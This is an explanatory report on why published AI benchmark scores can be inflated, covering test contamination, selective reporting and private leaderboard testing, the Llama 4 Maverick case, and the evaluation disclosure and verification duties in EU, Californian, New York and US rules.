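Around the start of 2024, small models began to outrank much larger ones on the Open LLM Leaderboard. A user reported in the leaderboard's forum, in *Potential data contamination with regards to ultrafeedback-binarized and Nectar datasets*, that two popular fine-tuning datasets contained prompts from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Hugging Face staff tested the suspect models and found them contaminated on at least that test. They flagged the models and hid them from the leaderboard's default view, but left them on the Hub.

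Users' reports were sometimes wrong. The first list included SOLAR 10.7B, whose developer had in fact used a cleaned copy of one of the datasets.

Hugging Face didn't check every model for test questions in its training data because the check needed probabilities that the leaderboard had not saved, and recalculating them would have taken a lot of computation. Users had to report models in the forum, and staff investigated each report by hand. Hugging Face rejected automatic flagging because people could use it against a competitor's model.

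Merging spread contaminated models faster than staff could flag them. In *The Unintended Consequences of Model Merging in the AI Landscape*, the user rishiraj described how other developers had built on Marcoroni-7B-v3, a high-scoring model with suspect ancestors. By the time its developer deleted it, many models on the leaderboard descended from it. Some were made by mlabonne, a prominent developer, who agreed that they should be flagged and apologised for unknowingly spreading the problem. Staff replied that they had no good way to make developers declare a model's parents or training data.

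Openly contaminated models spread in the same way. MichaelKarpe, in *[FLAG] Garrulus and Turdus based models*, listed merges built from Garrulus and its "less contaminated" successor, Turdus, and staff flagged them. At the time, every seven-billion-parameter model that ranked above mlabonne's NeuralBeagle14-7B appeared to be contaminated, and users had traced NeuralBeagle14-7B back to Marcoroni.

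Some users objected that flagged models were the best they had tried for dialogue and humour. One developer called the flagging a witch hunt and said the models had really improved. They may have been right about the models' quality, but nobody in these discussions offered a controlled comparison. Even a good model's score can be too high if its training data included test questions.

*ConStat* (2024) offers firmer evidence by comparing a model's benchmark score with the score expected from its results on a related reference test. It estimates that the top three seven-billion-parameter models on the leaderboard had scores inflated by 10 points or more on GSM8K and two other tests. The paper adds that training on the questions need not be the cause. Selection alone could have inflated the top scores, because the leaderboard had thousands of models and developers adjusted their merges until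 the scores rose.

### How common contamination is across hub models

No study appears to estimate what share of the models on a hub are contaminated. ConStat's three models were at the top of a leaderboard, where inflated scores are most likely. The 63 models in the GSM1k study were mostly well known. One forum user guessed from models' family trees that hundreds might be affected. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) compiles verdicts from earlier studies, most of them positive for contamination, but covers only a few widely used open models.

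An estimate would require a random sample of hub models with published scores, and new questions as difficult as those in the original tests. Records of which models were built from which others would reduce the work. One user of the leaderboard's forum suggested that testing a few popular parent models could identify many suspect descendants at once.

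## Selective reporting and close leaderboard rankings

A developer can mislead readers by choosing which accurate scores to publish, even if it never trained its model on test questions. Suppose it compares its model with an equally good rival on ten benchmarks, and luck decides each comparison. The model will win at least three about 95% of the time. The developer could then publish accurate scores for only three of those wins, and its model would appear better on every benchmark in the table.

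A model also looks better if the table leaves out its strongest competitor. A developer that copies competitors' scores instead of rerunning the tests may have several published figures to choose from, as with LLaMA 65B's two MMLU scores. Developers can pick the prompt or number of attempts that suits their own model. They usually finish training with several candidate versions, so they can publish the scores of whichever did best.

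### The best of several versions

The effect of testing many versions is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose a developer tests N versions that are all equally good. Each score equals their common true level plus independent random noise, which follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s. If Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x standard deviations, then

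P(all N scores are less than xs above the true level) = Φ(x)^N

For ten versions, this probability is one half when Φ(x) is 0.933, which makes x about 1.5. The best of the ten is therefore as likely as not to land more than 1.5s above the true level. Its average is slightly higher, at 1.54s. For other numbers of versions, the average excess is:

| Versions tested | Best score's average excess |
|---|---|
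| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56s |
| 5 | 1.16s |
| 10 | 1.54s |
| 27 | 2.00s |
| 50 | 2.25s |

The run-to-run noise calculated earlier for one hypothetical model on GPQA Diamond was 2.5 points. With that much noise, the best of ten runs would score almost four points above the model's average through luck.

Real versions of a model share most of their training, so they tend to get the same questions right by luck. If their scores have correlation ρ, only the noise they don't share can lift one version above the others, and the excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.5, the excess for the best of ten versions is about 1.1s.

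Real versions also differ in quality. If their true levels vary as much as the noise does, the best of ten scores about 2.2s above the average version, and typically half of that is real improvement. Picking the best version is sensible, but publishing the score used to pick it tends to overstate how good it is. If the developer retested that version on new questions, the score would still reflect the real improvement but not the luck that helped it get picked.

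### Private testing at Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, lets developers test unreleased models under false names. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined how developers used this option, using records of about two million head-to-head comparisons that covered 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find the private models, they collected 5,800 comparisons from the site itself in early 2025, along with the anonymous models' answers about their own identity.

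"The Leaderboard Illusion" found 27 private models from Meta on Chatbot Arena, all shortly before the company released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. A separate leaderboard for models that process images had another 16 from Meta. The paper found none from academic laboratories. Developers did not have to release these models or publish their scores.

Chatbot Arena converts votes into a rating. If one model's rating is d points higher than another's, its expected share of wins between them is

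1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 100 points thus means winning about 64% of the time, and a lead of 10 points about 51%.

The study gives inconsistent figures for how much private testing raises a score. Its summary of a simulation reports a gain of roughly 100 points from testing 10 versions, while the main text reports roughly 50 points from testing 20. If luck alone produced these gains, the first would require noise with a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second about 27. Arena, the company that runs the site, objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily, so the simulation could have produced almost any gain. Arena estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

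A rough calculation supports Arena on this point. If each version gets 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, its rating has a standard error of about 6 points, and the highest-rated of 50 equally good versions gains about 14 points by chance. A gain of 100 points is plausible only if the versions differ a lot in quality, in which case much of the gain reflects those differences.

Singh and colleagues also tested this on the real site. They entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, which received ratings of 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, but the objection stands because a developer that could discard the lower rating would gain four places through noise. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B received 1,097 and 1,059, with nine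 models between them. That gap is about twice its standard error, so at least part of it is probably a real difference.

Arena also denied giving large companies special treatment. It said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had capacity for, and that it published scores only for publicly available models. The programmer Simon Willison thought the study's most interesting finding was that companies could submit dozens of models and publish only the best, and was disappointed that Arena's first reply skipped it. The publication rule is meant to stop a developer from advertising one model with another's score, but the developer can still look at all the scores before deciding which model to release.

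Arena's better argument is that votes arriving after release gradually dilute any early luck. It promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. But if a rating is 11 points too high after 3,000 votes and the site pools old and new votes, another 2,000 will reduce the excess only to about 7 points.

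New votes also can't remove an advantage that comes from training. Developers who test private models collect more of the users' prompts. By running three versions instead of one, Singh and colleagues increased the share of prompts they collected from 5.9% to 19.4%. In a separate experiment, they raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, and the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of 500 prompts and a language model as the judge, so the result may not carry over to human voters.

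Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site. They disclosed this and said they began the study after noticing that the site showed one of their models to users less often than commercial rivals. In its reply, Arena disputed several of their calculations but not the count of 27 models from Meta. Singh and colleagues want the site to publish every submitted model's score permanently and to limit how many versions a developer can test at once, for example to three.

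### Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a high rating on Chatbot Arena. The rating belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation, which was different from the version people could download. Meta's announcement mentioned the experimental version, but readers could easily assume the rating applied to the downloadable model. Rerunning tests on the downloadable files could neither confirm nor refute the rating.

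Meta's other scores came under suspicion too. According to Briefly's *Yann LeCun*, many outside testers got results that did not match the company's. Particle.news' *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks* reports that Ahmad Al-Dahle of Meta attributed the gaps to differences between cloud services. Epoch AI's comparison of hosts showed such differences, and they may explain some of the low results, but not the Chatbot Arena rating, which belonged to a different version of the model.

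Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results", according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. LeCun added that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had lost confidence in everyone involved.

Even when every score is accurate, a table that combines results from different versions of a model can show performance that no single version achieves. Suppose one version scores 80 in mathematics and 60 in conversation, and another scores 60 and 80. Each averages 70, but a table that takes the better score in each category shows 80 for both.

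LeCun was leaving Meta after disagreements over its strategy and may have had little reason to be kind. Still, his account fits what outsiders had already established about the Chatbot Arena entry, and it is more damaging than Al-Dahle's explanation because it describes a deliberate choice. Without every version's score on every benchmark, nobody outside Meta can work out how much mixing versions raised the reported scores.

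### VIDRAFT's audit of 44 leaderboards

Hugging Face leaderboards show how narrow the leads are, but not how many versions a developer tried. In October 2026, the Korean company VIDRAFT audited the 44 official benchmark leaderboards that had entries and published the results on the developer site dev.to. *Leaderboards de IA en Hugging Face* (Blanco, 2026) summarises them. The 1,108 entries came from 102 organisations, and none had Hugging Face's "verified" badge. VIDRAFT itself led 11 of the leaderboards under the name FINAL-Bench.

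VIDRAFT has a commercial interest in these rankings. Its website, VIDRAFT's *Darwin* (2026), promotes its Darwin models with the claim that they are first on sixteen Hugging Face leaderboards. The site lists press coverage of the audit among the company's achievements, while acknowledging that it was a self-audit and not third-party verification. The audit was therefore partly advertising, but that makes the unflattering details more credible, since VIDRAFT gained nothing by pointing out how small some of its leads were. Seven of the eleven were:

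| Benchmark | VIDRAFT's score | Best rival's score | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDPBench | 83.65 | 83.60 | 0.05 |
| MMMU-Pro | 79.48 | 79.40 | 0.08 |
| MMLU-Pro | 88.12 | 88.00 | 0.12 |
| ExtractBench | 90.29 | 89.88 | 0.41 |
| GPQA | 94.44 | 93.50 | 0.94 |
| AIME 2026 | 100 | 97.70 | 2.30 |
| LEXam-hard | 45.72 | 40.82 | 4.90 |

The lead on GPQA was about two questions out of 198. The largest of the eleven leads, 16.53 points, was on LEXam, a test built from law exams.

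MMLU-Pro has 12,032 questions, so a lead of 0.12 points is about 14 questions. By the usual formula, each model's score has a standard error of about 0.30 points. If the two errors are unrelated, the standard error of the difference is 0.30 × √2, or about 0.42 points, which matches the audit's estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the lead then runs from about −0.7 to +0.9 points, so the data are compatible with either model being better.

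But both models answered the same questions, so some of the luck cancels out. Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, do not affect the lead. If only VIDRAFT's model is right on b questions and only the rival is right on c, then out of n questions

lead = (b − c)/n

standard error of the lead ≈ √(b + c)/n

The approximation works when the two models are close. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would disagree on about 2,500 questions, which again gives a standard error of 0.42 points. With a correlation of 0.5 between their answers, they would disagree on about 1,270, and the standard error would fall to 0.30 points, still more than twice the lead.

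A 14-question lead would be statistically significant only if the models disagreed on no more than about 50 of the 12,032 questions. Each got more than 1,400 wrong, so nearly all their mistakes would have to fall on the same questions, which is very unlikely for models from different developers. Confirming this would require each model's answers to every question, but the leaderboard shows only totals. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends that developers who compare models publish the paired differences, their standard errors and the correlations. Even then, the calculation would account only for chance. Any differences in the developers' prompts or grading software could easily change the gap by more than 0.12 points.

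VIDRAFT's score of 100 on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, counts only the model's most common answer from 16 attempts at each problem. The model's average accuracy was lower, at 98.75%. If that average covers the same 16 attempts at AIME's 30 problems, 6 of the 480 answers were wrong but did not affect the score.

Both figures are accurate. The average shows what a user can expect from one attempt, while the majority vote shows what the model can do with 16 times the compute. The gap can be much wider on a harder test. A model with a 70% chance of solving each problem in one attempt would average 70% but score at least about 93% by majority vote.

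The vote also makes VIDRAFT's lead look larger than it was. The runner-up's 97.70 can't come from one pass through 30 problems, since a single mistake would lower the score to 96.67, so it is probably an average over several runs. If so, the like-for-like lead is 1.05 points, not 2.30, or about a third of one problem.

VIDRAFT was more open about such details on the leaderboards than most of its competitors. All 11 of its leading entries had notes, compared with 17 of the 33 from other organisations. However, the list of first places on its website gives the AIME result as "Perfect 100%" without mentioning the vote.

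The rankings on the website also depend heavily on the choice of model and category. Seven models hold the sixteen first places. The site names the model in each case, but the headline credits them all to "Darwin". Meta's benchmark table for Llama 4 did not name the model behind each result, if LeCun is right. For the Chinese evaluation SuperCLUE, the site displays Darwin's second place in mathematics and science more prominently than its ninth place overall.

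SuperCLUE's results come from a third party, but that doesn't make them more precise. The mathematics and science scores on VIDRAFT's site, such as 76.32, 73.68 and 71.05, are all multiples of 1/38, which suggests a test of 38 questions. If so, Darwin finished one question behind OpenAI's GPT-6.1 and one ahead of the two models tied for third, and its score has a standard error of about 7 points. A developer with a wide choice of categories can usually find one where its model does well. Neuhof and Benjamini found in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* that model rankings varied substantially even between MMLU subjects.

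### How many leads are larger than chance

Neighbouring models on a crowded leaderboard are bound to have close scores. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) used question-by-question results for 395 models from the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard to test 394 leads between neighbouring models from different developers. Only three leads were statistically significant, even before any allowance for private testing. The median lead was 0.17 of its standard error. This doesn't mean that the top model is no better than the one ranked hundredth, because the tests compared only neighbours.

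Yang and Chen then asked how many hidden versions a developer could have tried before each significant lead stopped being significant. The first-place model led by 2.61 standard errors, which would happen by luck about 0.45% of the time in a single test. With 11 versions, the chance that at least one would do this well by luck could reach 5%, the usual cutoff for significance. That calculation makes no assumption about how similar the versions are. Assuming a correlation of at least 0.56 between their scores raises the maximum to about 17 versions, but allowing for uncertainty in the other estimates lowers it to eight. If the developer had tried 27 versions, as Meta did on Chatbot Arena, the lead would no longer be significant. Yang and Chen have no evidence of how many versions this developer tried.

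The correlation is hard to estimate even when all the versions are available. Yang and Chen trained several versions of a small Qwen model and tested them on MMLU and GSM8K. Across all questions, the correlation between versions was about 0.90, which suggests that picking the best would gain little. But the leaderboard weights the two benchmarks equally, and GSM8K's score is much noisier because it has less than a tenth as many questions as MMLU. GSM8K contributed 91% of the noise in the combined score, and the correlation between combined scores was 0.46. In the simple model above, the best of ten versions would gain 1.1s at that correlation, compared with 0.5s at 0.90. When Yang and Chen treated whole MMLU subjects, instead of single questions, as the randomly sampled units, the correlation rose to 0.92, so the size of the correction depends heavily on this choice.

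In simulations modelled on the leaderboard's second version, *The Leaderboard Lottery* found that the top-ranked model was truly the best in 0% to 58% of cases. On each of the six tasks, between 8 and 35 models could plausibly have been the best. The paper recommends that leaderboards publish this group instead of a single winner. Identifying the group requires only each model's score on each question.

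A group of plausible winners still doesn't show how many versions a developer discarded. Yang and Chen suggest that leaderboards ask developers how many candidates they had and require a record showing that they finalized the list before seeing any scores. A developer could still understate the number, and an outsider would have trouble proving it. Testing the chosen model on new questions avoids this problem, because the result doesn't depend on how many versions the developer tried.

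## What safety laws and codes ask developers to state, and who verifies it

A developer that tells a leaderboard it tried two versions of a model when it tried 27 will probably lose, at worst, its model's place on the leaderboard. Some recent laws go further and let an authority fine developers for false statements. But most don't cover ordinary benchmark scores, and they seldom require anyone other than the developer to examine the tests.

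People often confuse three duties that a law can place on developers. A duty to publish requires the developer to make its statement public. A duty to be truthful lets an authority punish the developer if the statement is false. A duty to be checked requires someone other than the developer to rerun or inspect the tests. Each can exist without the others. A developer may publish an accurate account of a badly run test that no outsider has examined, or file a full report with a regulator that the public never sees. A law that imposes the first two duties without the third relies on self-attestation, which means the authorities accept the developer's own statement as evidence that it has met a requirement unless they find a reason to doubt it.

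### General-purpose models under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has rules for general-purpose models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Sentiment classifiers like those that Kadasi and colleagues tested would normally fall outside this definition. The rules have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Developers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

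The European Commission's *Article 53*, the official text as amended up to July 2026, sets out the basic duties. A developer must keep technical documentation that covers the testing process and "the results of its evaluation", and provide it if the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, or a national authority asks for it. The developer must also give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand what it can and can't do. The only document the developer has to publish is a summary of the training content, so it could comply in full and still leave the evaluation section of its model card blank.

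The law is also vague about what the documentation should contain on testing. Annex XI of the EU AI Act lists the minimum contents. Its first section, which applies to every general-purpose model, covers the architecture, licence, training data, computing power and energy use, but not evaluation results. Only the second section, which applies to the most advanced models, requires evaluation results, along with the criteria and metrics. Article 53 still requires developers of other models to include results, but neither the article nor the annex specifies which tests to report or in how much detail. The Commission can adopt rules to make the documentation "comparable and verifiable", but for these rules Article 53 specifically mentions computing power and energy use, not test scores.

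Many models on a hub are exempt from even these documentation requirements. The exemption applies if the developer releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes its weights, architecture and usage information. The developer must still publish the training summary and have a copyright policy, but doesn't have to report any evaluation to anyone. A downloadable model may not qualify if its licence restricts modification or redistribution.

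This exemption removes the one legal duty that would have made the developer write down its test results. A reasonable argument for it is that outsiders can test an open model without the developer's help. However, evidence from hubs suggests that they seldom do, and that they often lack the settings needed to repeat the developer's test.

### The most advanced models and the Code of Practice

The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk from the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have such models, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

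The EU AI Act's Article 55 requires these developers to evaluate their models with standardised, state-of-the-art methods and to document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The developer carries out the evaluation itself, and the Article does not require an outside tester.

Much of the detail is in the Code, which companies can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the Act. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), 21 companies have signed all of it, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta and Alibaba, whose Llama and Qwen models are among the best known on the Hub, are not on the list. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act, but they have to find another way to show the Commission that they comply.

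The transparency chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) provides a standard form for the documentation that Article 53 requires. Signatories keep the completed documentation for ten years and show it to the authorities on request. The Code encourages them to publish some of it, as Digital Policy Alert notes, but doesn't require them to.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires much more of its signatories. They must give the AI Office a Model Report on each model with systemic risk, normally by the time they release it. The report must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding those risks. The developer must also explain how it ran and scored the tests, what it did to bring out the model's full abilities, and how scores compare across model versions and settings. The Hub's format for scores has no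 fields for most of this. Requiring "all" relevant results guards against selective reporting, although the developer decides which results are relevant.

The developer must also attach at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. A sample of five can reveal a widespread fault but will often miss a rarer one. If half of a model's answers were empty, the sample would have a 97% chance of including at least one of them. A fault that affects 5% of answers would appear only about 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23), and the AI Office would need 59 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing it. The Office can ask for a larger sample, but someone there must first decide that the evaluation deserves a closer look.

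The AI Office may also receive a model's evaluation results up to three weeks after the model goes on the market. If the office believes a company is acting in good faith, the company can delay the full report by up to 15 business days and send an interim one. The interim report explains why the company considers the risks acceptable and whether the model changes the wider risk landscape, but it doesn't have to include the test results.

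This chapter comes closer than any other regime covered here to requiring outside verification. It requires independent external evaluators to test the model in addition to the developer's own staff. Developers must give them adequate access, information and time, and the chapter describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Developers may not store or analyse the evaluators' test inputs and outputs without permission. But the evaluators don't have to repeat the developer's tests, so the developer may still be the only source for a score in the Model Report. The developer also chooses the evaluators, though it must explain its choice.

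A developer can skip outside testing in two cases. The first is when it searches early and still can't find a qualified evaluator, as long as it takes the added uncertainty into account. The second is when the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. To show this, the developer compares the two models on quick benchmarks of general and dangerous abilities. The new model must score no higher on any of them, allowing for a negligible margin of error and minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.

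A developer's own benchmark scores can thus determine whether anyone else tests the model, and here the developer benefits from a low score, which could occur by chance. Suppose both models are as inconsistent as the hypothetical one described earlier, for which the difference between two runs on GPQA Diamond had a standard error of 3.5 points. If the new model is really three points better, it would still score no higher than the old one about a fifth of the time when each is run once. The chapter makes a lucky pass less likely by requiring a match on every benchmark and a wide safety margin for such errors, but it doesn't say how wide the margin should be.

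According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Code has companies publish summaries of their Model Reports when this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* gives a broader and less accurate account, stating that companies must publish these summaries. The full results go only to the AI Office, which has to keep them confidential.

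### What the AI Office can do with a developer's statement

Under *Article 92* of the EU AI Act, the AI Office may evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, but it doesn't have to. It can use this power when the information it has requested is not enough to judge whether the developer complies, or when it wants to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Article doesn't require it to publish the results.

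When the AI Office does test a model, it can get far better access than the volunteers who rerun tests on a hub. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, lets the Office demand the weights, the source code, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and any access that the company's own employees have. The Office can set minimum standards for speed and capacity, which should prevent some of the hosting faults that Epoch AI found. It can also tell the company to turn off logging that would record the tests, so that the company can't train its next model on the questions.

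Under the regulation, the Commission also considers an expert's independence before appointing them. It looks at shared ownership, staff and resources, and any contracts with the developer or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. None of these automatically disqualifies an expert, which may be unavoidable when there are few qualified testers.

The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, refuses access to its model, or supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". Because negligence is enough, an honest mistake like the evaluation bug behind Reflection 70B's scores could lead to a fine if a developer repeated the wrong figures to the Commission. However, the ban on misleading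 information appears in the same clause as official requests for information, so it probably does not cover a false score that a developer posted only on a model card.

These enforcement powers have applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission says in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that technical discussions with companies are its first choice for assessing compliance, and that "in one important way, nothing changes in August". It will consider using its formal powers when discussions are not enough. This approach may get information from companies faster than legal proceedings would, but it also means that outsiders can't tell whether the AI Office has examined a particular evaluation or only filed it.

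Since July 2026, the Commission has also had a complaints channel for companies that build AI systems on general-purpose models and believe a model's developer has broken the rules. A researcher who fails to reproduce a score but has no product based on the model can't use this channel. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter saw gaps in whistleblower protection and recommended a dedicated channel for whistleblowers, who may be the only people able to report unpublished test runs.

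The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act to postpone its rules for high-risk AI systems but left the duties in Articles 53 and 55 unchanged. It also gave the AI Office new powers to inspect premises and examine a company's data. In the legal text, these powers concern AI systems, such as a chatbot that a company builds on its own model, although an unofficial guide with the same title describes them as powers over developers of general-purpose models. An inspection of the chatbot might turn up records of the model's tests, but the amendment created no new duty to check those tests.

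### California, New York and the US government

California relies more on publication. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and has no exemption for open models. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the most extensive duties. When they release a new model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, though they can comply by stating that none did.

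SB 53 as enacted also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. Large developers are also banned from making such statements about whether they follow their own published safety framework. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest evaluation error that might count as negligence in the EU could go unpunished in California. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the full set of duties.

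SB 53's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk usually wouldn't cover an inflated score on a mathematics or programming test, though general laws against deceptive advertising might. SB 53 doesn't require anyone to rerun or inspect the tests that a company summarises. Companies may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but they must describe what they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. The law protects some employees who report dangers or violations, which gives the attorney general one way to learn of a false statement.

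The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 required developers to keep enough detail about their tests for third parties to replicate them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that would bring it closer to California's law, which has no such rule. According to Hochul's announcement, the amended law requires large developers to publish information about their safety protocols and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The attorney general can sue over false statements or missing reports, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new state office will assess large developers, but the announcement included no requirement that it rerun their tests. The law was due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

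The US government has asked developers for access to their models instead of published statements. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which companies would let the government examine top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. That same month, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Companies might therefore hesitate to refuse a voluntary test, so the framework may come close to a licensing requirement in practice.

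Pre-release access could let the government check a developer's results before anyone relies on them. But unless the government publishes its own results, the public can't tell whether they match the developer's. A company that lied to the government about a test could be prosecuted under the general federal law against false statements, even if it took part voluntarily.

### The regimes side by side

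The table shows what each regime requires for evaluations. The entries for the two state laws describe SB 53 as enacted and the RAISE Act as Hochul announced it.

| Regime | What the developer must state | Published or filed | Must anyone else rerun or inspect the tests? | What can follow a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | Testing process and evaluation results | Filed on request | No, but the AI Office may test the model | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
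| EU AI Act: exempt open-source models | Nothing about evaluations | Neither | No, but the AI Office may test the model | The same fine, if the statement answers an official request |
| EU AI Act: models with systemic risk | Evaluation strategy, results, criteria and metrics; adversarial testing | Filed on request | No, but the AI Office may test the model | The same fine |
| EU Code of Practice: safety chapter | All results relevant to systemic risk, the methods, and at least five sample outputs per test | Filed around release; summary published if needed to manage risk | Outsiders must run tests, with two exceptions, but need not repeat the developer's | The AI Act's fines |
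| California: SB 53, large developers | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and outsiders' role | Published | No | Up to $1 million per violation, unless in good faith and reasonable |
| New York: RAISE Act | Information about safety protocols | Published | No such duty announced | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Nothing; companies may give the government access to the model | Neither | No, but the government may test models that companies submit | Possible prosecution for knowingly lying to the government |

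None of these regimes requires an outsider to repeat a developer's test and publish both results. The EU can impose the largest fines for false statements, but most of the statements are confidential. In California, anyone can read the statements, but they are summaries, and a reader would have trouble showing that one was false.

A duty to be truthful has little force if false statements are rarely discovered. Suppose a company faces the EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover for a false statement but has only a 5% chance of being caught. The expected fine is 0.15% of turnover, which the company might accept in order to release a model early. Its reputation would also suffer, but only if the falsehood were discovered. More frequent checks would strengthen the duty without higher fines.

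### What official guidance tells evaluators to report

The laws leave most of the technical detail to voluntary guidance. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology has drafted NIST AI 800-2, a set of practices for automated benchmark tests. The network of government AI institutes, some of whose members jointly tested Llama 3.1 405B, has since built on the draft. The network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, published several papers in 2026.

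Canada's industry department, ISED, wrote the guidance most relevant to self-reported scores, *What information should AI evaluators share?* It asks both developers and outside testers to state the test's purpose and method, the exact version of the model, settings such as the temperature and prompts, the uncertainty in the result, and any conflict of interest. If a second model grades the answers, the evaluator should also name that model's version, publish its prompt and report how much people checked its decisions. Developers who followed this advice would fill most of the gaps that Reuel and colleagues found in the public record.

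ISED wants almost every score to come with a confidence interval. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% interval of 74% to 89%. The interval extends further below the score than above it because ISED appears to use Wilson's method, which suits small tests better than the simple formula given earlier. ISED adds that a rival's score of 87 might not show that the rival is better, since the two intervals overlap, though a question-by-question comparison could still reveal a real difference.

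The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* gives third-party evaluators more detailed advice on running tests. It says they should always score different models' answers in the same way, but may adapt the prompts to each model if they want to find out the most it can do. This partly answers the dispute over whether a common setup is fair. It also advises evaluators who adjust a test over several runs to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the score. If a developer published such a record, readers would know how many attempts it took to reach the reported score.

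The institutes want evaluators to keep some details private. ISED advises them to withhold material that could help someone build a weapon or get around a model's safeguards, and to keep back a large share of the test questions so that developers can't train on them. Governments and other trusted bodies could receive more detail than the public. Withholding questions makes contamination less likely but scores harder to reproduce, because readers who can't see the questions have to trust whoever holds them. ISED would have impartial third parties, such as the institutes, hold them.

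*International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* is the UK AI Security Institute's summary of the institutes' discussions. They agree that reports should allow others to repeat a test in principle and that templates help, but not on how flexible the templates should be. A rigid template makes scores easier to compare but may not suit an unusual test, while a flexible one lets a developer leave out an awkward detail.

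No authority fines developers for ignoring this guidance, but it could gain some legal weight in Europe. The Code's safety chapter requires evaluations to be rigorous and reproducible but does not specify every setting a developer must record, so the AI Office could use the institutes' papers to judge whether a Model Report meets that standard. For an ordinary open model on the Hub, following the guidance remains voluntary.

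## Whether the findings on hubs carry over to safety claims

Developers' scores on model hubs are often poorly documented, outsiders seldom check them, and some have turned out to be too high. Safety documents also consist mainly of developers' statements about their own models, so a regulator who accepts a company's account of its own safety tests is in much the same position as someone reading a model card. This suggests that regulators should expect the same faults in safety documents.

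This argument relies on an imperfect comparison between results on model hubs and safety claims. The developers who write safety documents are mostly different from those who report results on hubs, outsiders have less access to their models, and developers would prefer a low score on some safety tests.

### Large companies and hobbyists

Individuals uploaded about 88% of the hub models that Chakraborti and colleagues surveyed, and many of these uploaders lose nothing by leaving a model card blank. The EU's strictest rules apply to perhaps 5 to 15 companies, which can pay specialists to run their tests and face fines if they mislead the authorities. Hobbyists' empty model cards are therefore poor evidence about the reports that large companies prepare for the AI Office.

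Large companies' scores have had problems too. Meta advertised Llama 4 Maverick with a rating that belonged to a different version, and OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. These cases are more relevant to safety documents than the average model card is, but they don't show how common such problems are, because we only know about the ones somebody noticed.

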